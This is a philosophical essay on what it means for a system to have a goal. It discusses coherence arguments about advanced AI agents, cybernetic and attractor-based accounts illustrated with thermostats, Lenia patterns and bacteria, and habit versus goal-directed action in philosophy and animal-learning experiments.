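Not every agent with circular preferences will lose money this way, either. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and works backwards. If it ever holds B, it will pay to swap it for A, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 3 poorer. Refusing would leave it with C and only 1 poorer, which it prefers on both counts. So it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid 1 for something it prefers to A. Philosophers have designed more complicated pumps for agents that look ahead, but the simple version only works on agents that take each offer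 as it comes.

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much broader conclusion from such cases. They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid strategies that are certain to lose it something, and would therefore behave as if it were maximising *expected utility*. An agent's *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes according to how the agent ranks them. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For example, a gamble with a one-in-four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 2. Arguments of this kind are known as *coherence arguments*. An agent that maximised expected utility would have ends that fit together perfectly, because a single scale would settle every conflict between them.

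### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches at random gets the highest possible score at every step if the function assigns 1 to the action the robot in fact takes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action. So we can't infer that a system pursues anything just because it can be described as maximising expected utility.

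We can excuse the agent in the money pump the same way. Perhaps it wanted to own A, then C, then B, then A again, and thought the experience was worth 3. Most people would find this far-fetched, but people do pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home, as Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. They wanted the trip, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

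One response is to stop utilities from depending on the whole history. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, for example, only the state at some final time has value, so a sequence of twitches can't be valuable for its own sake. But if every final state has the same value, every way of behaving is equally good, so one must also assume that the agent prefers some final states to others. Shah replies that such proposals need a reason to expect the system to care about future states, and the theorems don't supply one. He thinks there may be good reasons, such as that people will want to build systems that achieve things. Training that rewards results would probably weed out systems that trade in circles. But this is a claim about how people train AI systems, and one could make it without mentioning expected utility.

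Grace's own reply is that an agent is coherent if its behaviour makes sense given the preferences it *actually* has, not those an observer could make up for it. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy where it is. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we would expect the quarrelling couple to drive off once they settle their disagreement.

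Her example of a single agent is a software assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes she upgraded for. If the assistant really prefers better memberships and lower bills but weighs them inconsistently, both it and its developer have a reason to change how it weighs them, even though one could invent a utility function for which this outcome was ideal.

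Grace thinks that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business, wastes effort even if none of them is trying to thwart the others. Resolving the conflict would let it move further in some direction. This is plausible, and Shah's example of the twitching robot does not refute it, because the claim is about what tends to happen. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, notes that humans have remained incoherent for a very long time, and says that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences. We therefore need to ask whether a system has goals at all before asking whether coherence would improve them.

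### Thornley and Bales on avoiding exploitation

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes the inference that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. In the theorem people most often cite, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't cover exploitation, so the inference also requires showing that an agent that violates an axiom can be exploited.

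The circular preferences violate Transitivity. Thornley concentrates on *Completeness*, which says that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People seem to violate it. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still prefer neither, you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

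A trader could exploit the gap if you made two trades, but your preferences don't force you to make both. Suppose you have the egg, and he offers you the album for it. He then offers you an egg with a small scratch for the album. You have no objection to either trade, so you might accept both and finish with a worse egg than you started with. Thornley suggests never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, you can swap the egg for the album and then refuse the scratched egg. He argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers.

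The point matters for the other axioms too, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them, in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, assume Completeness. Some readers complained that Thornley was quarrelling over the word "theorem", and one commenter in a discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* argued that he needed a stronger case against Completeness and against other ways of constructing money-pump arguments. The complaint about the word may be fair, but an agent that follows his policy can still pursue two ends without a common scale for them and without losing out.

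The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down and act accordingly. In effect, the agent makes up for having ends that don't fit together by being more consistent over time. The woman in Bratman's theory does much the same when she settles on Lisbon and then stops comparing it with everywhere else.

Adam Bales doubts, in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, that advanced systems would avoid exploitation completely. Companies face fierce competition, and many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no director has them. Suppose one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The boards evidently survive this, perhaps because hardly anyone can exploit the cycle.

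Bales also thinks the protection is limited, because fraudsters usually exploit people by lying to them, which works just as well on someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Making every decision fit a single scale takes a great deal of computation, and designers might do better to put that effort into teaching a system about finance, for example. An agent with circular preferences may even have reason not to "repair" them in a successor. If it prefers C to A, it won't want to build a successor that pays to get A instead of C.

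One axiom, *continuity*, has no proper exploitation argument. It requires, roughly, that an agent accept a sufficiently small risk of something very bad for a good enough prize. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Doing so may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales thinks the pressure to be competent is still likely to push advanced systems towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often or in which someone could actually exploit them. This is close to Grace's position. That pressure is a good reason to expect a system that trades every day to stop making series of trades that return it to where it started, but it gives little reason to expect that all the system's goals can be measured on one scale.

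### How much unity a goal needs

Some unity follows from the definition of goal-directedness. A system must stay disposed towards the same end for long enough to return to its course after a disturbance, and across enough situations to reach that end from varied starting points. The two-year-old meets this requirement until the dog comes in. Her ends don't need to fit together, and the nurses' end doesn't need a single bearer. So pursuing a goal requires only slight unity, not the kind that philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss intentions.

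A high degree of unity would not show that a system has intentions either. A thermostat is more unified than almost any person, because it has only one goal, with no others to conflict with it, and it can keep to that goal for years in any weather.

Unity is still useful, but how much depends on the goal. It makes little difference when a person wants a biscuit, but learning Portuguese requires wanting to learn it for longer than two months. Fit between ends matters most when they compete for the same time or money. Having a single bearer mainly avoids the need to pass on information, and the nurses can manage without one as long as each reads the chart.

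## Goals as states that a system's dynamics converge on

If pursuing a goal takes so little unity, having a goal might just mean having a steady disposition towards an end. Someone could then discover a system's goals by studying how its state changes over time, as she could discover where a marble settles. On this view, thermostats, kidneys and falcons can all have goals, whether or not they intend anything. The oldest difficulty with the view is that marbles would seem to have goals too.

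### From anti-aircraft guns to attractors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close a gap between their present state and another.

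In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that all purposeful behaviour requires *negative feedback*, in which a deviation from some value causes a change that reduces the deviation. A heat-seeking missile, for example, keeps measuring how far off target it is and steers to reduce the error. A snake striking at a frog may get no signal from the frog once the strike has begun, so the strike itself involves no feedback.

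In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor called the paper highly original and provocative, but doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly referring to human purposes. He later said that the philosopher R. B. Perry had published almost the same thesis in 1917, with thermostats and steam engines as examples.

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) introduced *directive correlation*, a concept meant to be more general than feedback. It is a match between what a situation requires and what an animal does, across a range of possible situations. When a chicken pecks at a grain, the grain's position determines where the peck has to land and, through the chicken's eyes and nerves, affects where it does land. Had the grain been an inch to the left, the peck would have been too. You can't see directive correlation in a single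 peck, because a mechanical chicken that always hits the same spot will sometimes hit a grain.

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) uses Nagel's term for such accounts, *system-property* theories. According to these theories, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it works now, regardless of its history. A machine that came together by accident could therefore have a goal. As Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950, a weapon could be directed at people its designer never meant to kill.

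Nagel's tests were plasticity and persistence. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates them with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, both at rates that depend on how much water the blood contains. The level returns to about 90% after the animal drinks or sweats.

Heylighen tries to derive all of these features from the idea of an attractor. Every attractor by definition has *equifinality*, which means that different initial states lead to the same final state. Plasticity follows because trajectories reach the attractor by different routes, and persistence follows because a disturbance that leaves the system in the attractor's basin only gives it a new starting state. Negative feedback is a common way to produce an attractor, since it makes deviations shrink.

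### Working through a thermostat

Suppose that *T* is the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, that we measure time in hours, and that

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − outside) + 0.9(20 − *T*)

The first term is the heat that leaks out, a tenth of a degree per hour for every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside. The second term is the heating. The set point is 20, and the thermostat warms the room by 0.9 degrees per hour for every degree by which it is too cold. (Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one adjusts the heat smoothly, and it cools the room above 20.)

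The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, at *T* = 18 + 0.1 × outside. So the room settles at 19 degrees when it is 10 outside and at 18 when it is 0. Without heating, the room's temperature would fall by the full 10 degrees. The room also recovers from disturbances. If an open window lowers the temperature by 4 degrees, the shortfall is about 1.5 degrees one hour after the window is shut and 0.5 after two.

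The room can't stay at 20 degrees while it is colder outside, because at 20 the heating would be off and heat would still leak out. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 19, where the heating adds 0.9 degrees per hour and the leak removes the same amount. A stronger heating response brings the room closer to the set point, as the table shows.

| Outside | No heating | Weak (0.1) | As above (0.9) | Strong (9.9) |
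|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 19.8 |

Engineers can eliminate the gap by adding a component that accumulates the error, so the heating increases for as long as the room is too cold. The temperature can then settle only at 20 degrees.

Without that component, it is unclear whether the goal is the attractor or the set point. If goals are attractors, the thermostat's goal changes with the weather, from 19 degrees on one day to 18 on another. Principia Cybernetica Web, whose entry on goals Heylighen co-wrote, identifies the goal state with the thermostat's setting. The setting stays at 20 in any weather, but the room never reaches it unless it is also 20 outside. The entry also allows a goal to be a range of acceptable states, such as a human body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees. A range from 18 to 20 would include both the attractor and the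 set point here, but with the weak heating the two are 5 degrees apart on a mild day.

In the minimal sense of "goal", I think the system's goal is 19 degrees, because that is the temperature it maintains. The set point of 20 helps explain why it maintains 19, and gives a standard by which the room is one degree too cold. The person who lives there might want either temperature. If she likes 19 degrees and has learned what the dial does, she will leave it at 20.

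Samengo argues that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. A thermostat and a room together maintain 19 degrees, but neither does so alone, because the thermostat has no room to heat and the room's temperature changes with the weather.

When it is 10 degrees outside, the equation simplifies to d*T*/d*t* = −(*T* − 19). This is also the equation for an unheated, badly insulated room when it is 19 degrees outside. You could tell the two rooms apart by waiting for the weather to change or switching off the power, but not by opening a window and watching the temperature recover.

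### The marble also returns to rest

An unheated room returns to the outside temperature, and a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl. Both systems are persistent and plastic, yet few people would say either has a goal. Nagel admitted that if such systems counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

He therefore required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be *independent*, meaning that at any given moment, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and partly close the steam valve. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The marble doesn't meet this requirement, because its distance from the bottom determines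 the force that pushes it back.

Bedau tests several versions of this condition. If it requires only independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes meets it, because gravity and temperature are independent. But the rubber band hardly gives the pendulum a goal. If the condition requires two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated rules out too much, because it excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel's later version required that the system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, bring about the balance. But the marble's return also depends on structure, since the marble no longer comes back if the bowl is broken.

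These examples refute the condition as Nagel stated it. Disconnecting a governor still differs from smashing a bowl, since it leaves both parts intact, but it is hard to see why that difference should decide whether something has a goal. Bedau concludes that no fact about dynamics will decide this, and that the marble lacks a goal because nothing benefits from its return.

Heylighen's solution is to require that the attractor be far from equilibrium. He denies that the marble's return shows "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness" (quoted in Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*). The marble needs no power to stay where it is, whereas the heated room drifts to the outside temperature if the power fails. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) compares a leaf with a sailing boat.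 The wind moves both, but the leaf goes wherever the wind blows and the boat can zigzag against it.

The energy condition in Heylighen's definition also keeps death from counting as a goal. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) observes that the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death. If goals were simply attractors, death would therefore be every organism's goal. But a corpse takes no energy to maintain, so death doesn't meet the condition.

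But the condition still includes too many systems. A candle flame, for example, needs a constant supply of fuel and recovers from a light breath. *A Matter of Time* lists a flame and a hurricane alongside a thermostat and a cell, and argues that returning to an attractor is too weak a test of agency. Heylighen could consistently accept that flames are goal-directed to a low degree, but he would then have less reason to deny that marbles are too.

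The condition may also exclude too much. Cool and colleagues studied Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid whose cells each hold a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting patterns hold their shape and glide across the grid. The researchers made parts of the grid invisible to these patterns by leaving those parts out of the averages. They then tested four patterns in ten such environments, starting each pattern in 360 different directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions, where they might have broken up, although nobody had designed them to do so. The fourth usually broke up when it reached an invisible region.

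To find out why, the researchers hid small patches of each pattern. Hiding part of the right side made the pattern turn left. It turned most sharply only after it had become badly distorted, apparently close to the edge of its basin. They conclude that the patterns avoid danger without representing it, through the same dynamics that preserve their shape.

Lenia's rule does not include energy, so Heylighen's definition excludes these patterns however flexibly they behave. Cool and colleagues suggest instead ranking systems, including the marble, by the structure of their attractors and basins, though they leave open whether such a measure is possible. The energy condition does distinguish systems that must use energy to maintain their state from those that don't, but the Lenia patterns and the flame suggest that it does not separate systems with goals from systems without them.

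Heylighen uses attractors to explain the origin of goals as well as their nature. He thinks sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in networks of chemical reactions. Busseniers and colleagues give a simple example in which substance *a* turns into *b*, *b* into *c*, and *c* back into *b*. Nothing replaces *a*, so it runs out, while *b* and *c* keep producing each other. They suggest regarding each substance as having the goal of remaining. This seems too generous, because *b* and *c* could be settling into an ordinary chemical equilibrium that takes no energy to maintain. The example shows how a self-sustaining set can emerge from a larger one, but it doesn't yet meet Heylighen's own definition of a goal.

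### The sought object may not exist

In a 1963 discussion that Tugby reports, the philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat seems to have the goal of catching a mouse. The 1943 paper claimed that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal, but here there is no mouse to send them. The salmon that swims home to a dried-up stream raises the same problem.

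Attractors help if the end is possible and something merely prevents it. If you catch the marble halfway down, the bottom is still its attractor. They help less with the cat, because in a house without mice no trajectory ends with a caught mouse. One has to consider what the cat would do in a different house:

The cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would persist until it caught it.

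Tugby shows that conditions like this fail in the same ways as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. It is then false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, although the cat is now waiting for one. One could add "provided that nothing gets in the way", but if anything that stops the cat counts as getting in the way, the condition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Scheffler pointed out another difficulty. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream, although it isn't waiting for cream.

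Tugby suggests that we might accept goal-directedness as a real property that explains what the cat would do, and stop trying to define it in terms of what the cat would do. This would mean giving up the original aim of reducing goals to mechanisms. The salmon case seems to me a bigger problem for defining goal-directedness than for detecting it, since we can find out whether a glass is fragile without a perfect definition of "fragile". The cream case is more troubling because it leaves us unsure what the goal is, even if we are confident that the cat has one.

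Another difficulty is that many goals end when the system achieves them. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) treats a goal state as an attractor and requires that an individual who reaches its goal stay there forever. But a woodpecker that finds a grub eats it and looks for another. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, therefore treat goals as *transient* attractors. This fits the two-year-old who wanted a biscuit, because her attractor disappears when the dog comes in.

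### Failure and error

Rosenblueth and his colleagues knew that a purposeful system can fail. They described patients with damage to the cerebellum who try to lift a glass of water to their mouths. The hand overshoots, then overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until the water spills. This is negative feedback that corrects too much or too late. (*The Things We Do* notes that "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only in the name of this condition, purpose tremor.)

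In such cases the trajectory never converges on the goal, so we can't identify the goal by looking for an attractor. We can tell that the patient is trying to drink because her corrections depend on where the glass is relative to her mouth.

A harder case is a system that reliably reaches the wrong state. Suppose the thermostat's sensor reads 3 degrees too high. With 10 degrees outside, the room now settles at 16.3. If the goal is the attractor, the system has the goal of keeping the room at 16.3 and achieves it. Bedau objects more generally that a faulty system would count as having a different goal rather than as failing to reach its goal. Tugby mentions a bird of prey that systematically wounds its victims without killing them. Its behaviour would suggest that it aims to wound.

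A thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor reads 3 degrees too high behaves exactly like one with an accurate sensor and a set point of 17. Both heat the room at the rate 0.9(17 − *T*). The temperature changes therefore don't show whether the sensor is wrong or the dial is mislabelled, so they can't establish that the goal is 20 and the room is too cold.

We say the sensor is wrong because we know what the manufacturer intended and what the numbers on the dial mean. For organisms, Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard of correctness in how an organism maintains itself, whereas many philosophers would look for it in the organism's evolutionary history. We can use a dynamical account to describe how something pushed a system out of its basin or delayed it, but to say that the system went to the wrong place, we need a standard that comes from more than its path towards the attractor.

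### One system may have several attractors

At certain concentrations of an artificial chemical that switches on the genes for using lactose, an *E. coli* cell can stably make either a lot of the proteins that take up and digest lactose or hardly any. Which state it is in depends on its history, and its descendants tend to stay in the same state. *How can we think the complex?* makes the general point that a tiny disturbance can decide which of two attractors a system enters, after which even major disturbances have little effect.

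Heylighen's definition makes a goal relative to a basin. A cell in one basin maintains one condition, and would maintain the other if something had pushed it across the boundary. It would be odd to say that the cell has two conflicting goals, or that it has none because there are two possibilities. But there may be no answer to what *the* goal of such a system is unless we specify its state. Some researchers also describe conversations between language models as settling into attractors.

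A system can have a single goal but many possible final states. When the Lenia patterns recover from a disturbance, they regain their shape but may face a new direction. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*. The attractor is a family of states with the same shape but different positions and headings. Because the pattern can keep its shape whatever its heading, it can turn away from danger. People often have goals like this. For example, someone who wants a seat on a train may not care which seat she gets.

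### What guides the bacterium

The philosopher Michael Trestman distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. The *explicit* kind involves a representation of the goal state. The *implicit* kind is a purely causal pattern, in which behaviour converges on a result under many conditions and this convergence fits the rest of what the system does. Busseniers and colleagues similarly require the parts of the system to work together. The marble presumably fails Trestman's test, because it does nothing else that its return could fit with.

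The bacterium can have an implicit goal even though it changes direction at random, as long as its runs last longer when it is heading towards the sugar. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, and it is equally likely to go either way after each tumble. An average run towards the sugar covers 30 micrometres and an average run away covers 20, so the cell gains on average 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres per second.

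The cell responds only to changes in concentration, so it soon returns to its usual rate of tumbling in any uniform solution, strong or weak. After it reaches the place with the most sugar, it keeps swimming away and coming back, so it never enters a state that it cannot leave. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* suggests measuring such cases by the "attractiveness" of a region, the probability that the system enters the region minus the probability that it leaves.

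Trestman also thinks that an implicit goal can differ from what a behaviour evolved to do, as with the plankton that keep the light around them constant. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The cell converges on them as reliably as on sugar, so on a dynamical account reaching them is its goal, even though the response presumably evolved because it usually leads to food. An inventor may spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but no possible system converges on that result. Trestman thinks that an impossible goal like this probably has to be explicit.

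According to the biologist Daniel McShea, something outside the bacterium guides it. CLEA, a research centre in Brussels, summarises his "field theory" as the view that goal-directedness arises when a higher-level field directs a lower-level entity immersed in it. For the bacterium, the field is the sugar gradient, which is much larger than the cell and extends wherever the cell may drift. This explains the cell's plasticity and persistence. The field acts on the cell through ordinary physical causes, and Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that the account is compatible with determinism.

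McShea is right that the cell depends on the gradient to find the direction of the sugar, but the gradient does not determine how the cell responds. A mutant without working receptors wanders at random in the same gradient, and bacteria swim away from some chemicals, so something inside the cell determines whether a gradient guides it up or down. The view also has the same problem with the marble, since a bowl guides a marble from almost anywhere inside it. And it applies less naturally to a woman planning a trip to Lisbon, who has no gradient to follow, unless her plan can count as the higher-level thing that directs her movements.

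### Mouse neurons that track progress

An animal's brain can keep track of a goal in a way that the bacterium cannot. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) trained mice to visit four rewarded places in order and then start again from the first. They repeated this with many sets of places, always in a loop of four. Experienced mice learned this structure. On the first round of a new set, they could head straight from the fourth place back to the first, a step they had never taken in that set.

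The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex and found that the activity of most of them followed the mouse's progress towards its next goal. One neuron might be most active just after the mouse set off, another about halfway, and another as it arrived. The pattern stretched when the next goal was further away, so the halfway neuron responded to the fraction of the journey completed.

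Such a neuron does not by itself represent a particular goal, just as a progress bar can show that a download is half finished without showing which file it is. But the researchers also found that some of these neurons were active at a fixed interval in the task after the mouse had taken a particular step, such as visiting a particular place. For example, one neuron might respond when the mouse was two goals past that place. Because the task is a loop, the mouse would then also be two goals away from its next visit. Together, these neurons carried information about the whole sequence of steps to come.

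I think this second group of neurons does represent the mouse's goals, in the modest sense that its activity stands for places the mouse has yet to reach and varies with those places. The bacterium's chemical memory registers only whether conditions have been improving. A stronger conclusion would need evidence that the mouse uses this information, such as an experiment in which altering these neurons' activity sent the mouse to a different place. Even then, the activity might represent where the mouse is going without being a commitment to go there.

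## Habits and habit-like regularities in minds, nature and language models

A man who moved house last month drives home from work and finds himself outside his old address. He stopped at red lights and went around some roadworks on the way, so his driving was directed at the old house in the minimal sense. But he didn't want to go there, and would have said so if a passenger had asked.

He was acting from *habit*, an acquired disposition to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. Repetition strengthens the disposition. Some philosophers treat habit as the clearest case of purpose without reflection. Experimental psychologists define habit by contrast with goal-directed action, so by their definition the drive to the old house had no goal.

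### Peirce on final causes and laws of nature

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "habit" for any general tendency to behave in a certain way under certain circumstances. In this sense, a stream forms a habit as it carves its bed.

In a 1902 manuscript, Peirce described final causation as bringing about a general kind of result, by whatever route. He thought it a mistake to assume that every final cause is a purpose, since purposes are only the kind of final cause we know best. He also held that a final cause needs ordinary causes to carry it out, as a court needs a sheriff to enforce its orders.

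If someone opens a valve between a tank of oxygen and a tank of nitrogen, the gases end up evenly mixed, although no molecule has to take any particular path. Peirce noticed that such processes run in one direction towards a final state, and suggested the word "finious" for anyone who found "teleological" too strong. The marble in its bowl is also finious, so Peirce's account includes the cases that Nagel wanted to exclude. That probably would not have worried Peirce, because he thought mind and matter differ only in degree.

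In "The Architecture of Theories" (1891), Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that the laws of nature are themselves habits. On his view, the universe began with chance events and a slight tendency to repeat what had already happened. This tendency grew stronger with each repetition. His reason was that laws need explaining as much as anything else does, and explaining one law by another leaves the second law unexplained.

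Physicists can check one consequence of this metaphysical claim. If laws are habits still forming, they should be slightly irregular, or should have been different in the past. Uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon sustained a natural nuclear reaction almost two billion years ago, and the isotopes it left suggest that the strength of electromagnetism has changed since then by at most about one part in ten million. Peirce could reply that nature had settled into its habits long before that, and physicists could not distinguish a perfectly settled habit from a law that had always held by any measurement.

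### Ravaisson, Dewey and Bourdieu

In *Of Habit* (1838), the French philosopher Félix Ravaisson started from the observation that repetition dulls what people passively feel and makes what they do easier. A pianist learning a piece thinks of the next chord and then moves her hand to it. With practice, the interval between thought and movement shrinks until she no longer has to think of the chord. Ravaisson thought that her purpose had fused with the movement, which remains directed at it without reflection. He then argued by analogy that instinct and growth are also purposive, and that nature is the limit that habit approaches as reflection fades.

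Experiments can test the claim about practice by measuring how much attention a movement takes. The claim about nature is metaphysical, and its analogy with habit is weakest on the central question of purpose. It is plausible to look for purpose in a pianist's habit because she once played each chord deliberately, but a plant never deliberated about its roots. Even the pianist's effortless playing does not show whether her purpose remains or only the movements do.

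John Dewey argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that habits are active tendencies and do not wait passively until someone uses them. His example is a man with bad posture who is told to stand up straight. The man tries, but ends up standing badly in a different way, because wishing does not replace his habit. Dewey thought that people form explicit aims, which he called "ends-in-view", within activity that is already under way, usually when something blocks it. For example, people were already shooting when they set up targets to help them do it better. This claim about how aims form is mostly empirical, and one could test it by recording whether people deliberate more when their routines fail. Dewey also identified a person's habits with her *will*, but that is a proposal about how to use the word.

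The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu applied a similar idea to societies. In *The Logic of Practice* (1980), he argued that growing up in certain conditions gives people a *habitus*, a lasting set of dispositions that can produce actions suited to their outcomes "without presupposing a conscious aiming at ends". For example, a tennis player runs to where the ball will land without calculating. Bourdieu thought that, in the same way, children from poor families often come to want roughly what they are likely to get.

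Jon Elster objected that a pattern of behaviour can suit a social class without occurring *because* it suits the class. Bourdieu's theory does offer a mechanism, since upbringing fits people's dispositions to their conditions. It also predicts that dispositions will lag behind when conditions change. In his native Béarn, in south-west France, Bourdieu described bachelor farmers who stood at the edge of a Christmas dance without joining in. They had grown up expecting the kind of marriage that families used to arrange around land, but many young women now preferred men from the towns. A man consciously pursuing a wife would presumably have changed his approach sooner. This evidence is only suggestive, because the bachelors may have understood the change but been unable to do anything about it.

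### The devaluation test

Psychologists can create such a lag in the laboratory and rule out more of the alternatives. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did so in "Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981):

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, which came regardless of whether they pressed.
2. With no lever available, the experimenters followed one of the foods with an injection that made the rats ill, until they refused to eat it. Some rats came to refuse the food they had worked for, and others the free food.
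3. The experimenters gave the lever back and counted the presses, but delivered no food.

The rats pressed less if they had come to refuse the food they worked for. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. Illness had never followed a press, so the rats had not simply been punished for pressing. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general does not explain the difference. No food arrived in the last stage, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something nasty.

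In 1982, Adams reported that the result depends on how long the rats have practised. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after the devaluation. Rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good, although they would not eat what they had worked for. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual. (A related test gives the food just as often without a press. A goal-directed animal should then slow down, because pressing no longer makes a difference.)

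People sometimes behave like the well-practised rats. In "The Pull of the Past" (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Among those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, people given stale popcorn ate about as much as people given fresh. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their non-dominant hand. Researchers have found it harder to produce new habits in human volunteers. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five experiments had failed to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

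An animal can also fail the test for reasons other than habit. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. They first had to learn that the food is worth less when they aren't hungry. So an experimenter has to check that the devaluation has worked before concluding that the response is a habit.

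### Two ways to choose a lever

"Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control" (Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, 2005) explained these results with two controllers. A *model-based* controller stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and uses this to calculate the value of an action when choosing. A *model-free* controller stores only one number for each action, a running estimate of how much reward has followed it.

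Suppose pressing a lever yields food worth 10, and pulling a chain yields sugar water worth 6. After each action, the model-free controller updates its number for that action:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

After long training, the values are close to 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain. An experimenter now makes the food worthless while the rat is away from the lever.

| | Lever before | Lever after | Chain | Choice after |
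|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 10 | 0 | 6 | Chain |
| Model-free | 10 | 10 | 6 | Lever |

The model-based controller looks up what the lever produces, finds that the food is now worth 0, and chooses the chain. The model-free controller has no record that its value of 10 for the lever came from food, so devaluing the food can't affect that value. It changes only after further presses. If no food arrives, the value falls to 9, then 8.1, and drops below 6 after five presses. It would fall in the same way if the food were still good, so the experimenters need a control group.

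Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has both a model-based and a model-free controller and uses whichever has the less uncertain estimate. The model-based controller makes better use of a few experiences, but its long calculations introduce errors. As training continues, the model-free estimate becomes reliable and the brain switches to it, as seems to have happened in Adams's well-practised rats.

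It is still uncertain whether habits involve stored values at all. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in "Habits Without Values" (2019) that repetition alone might strengthen a response, regardless of reward. This account is closer to the ordinary idea of a habit, and it would explain why people keep up routines that were never especially rewarding.

### What the well-practised rat is after

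The well-practised rat is still goal-directed in the minimal sense, because it crosses the cage from wherever it is and pushes the lever down with whichever paw is convenient. Peirce would presumably have said that a general kind of result, a lowered lever, comes about by whatever route is available. A psychologist would call the pressing a habit because it does not depend on how much the rat currently values the outcome. Since both are describing the same behaviour, much of their disagreement is about what "goal" means.

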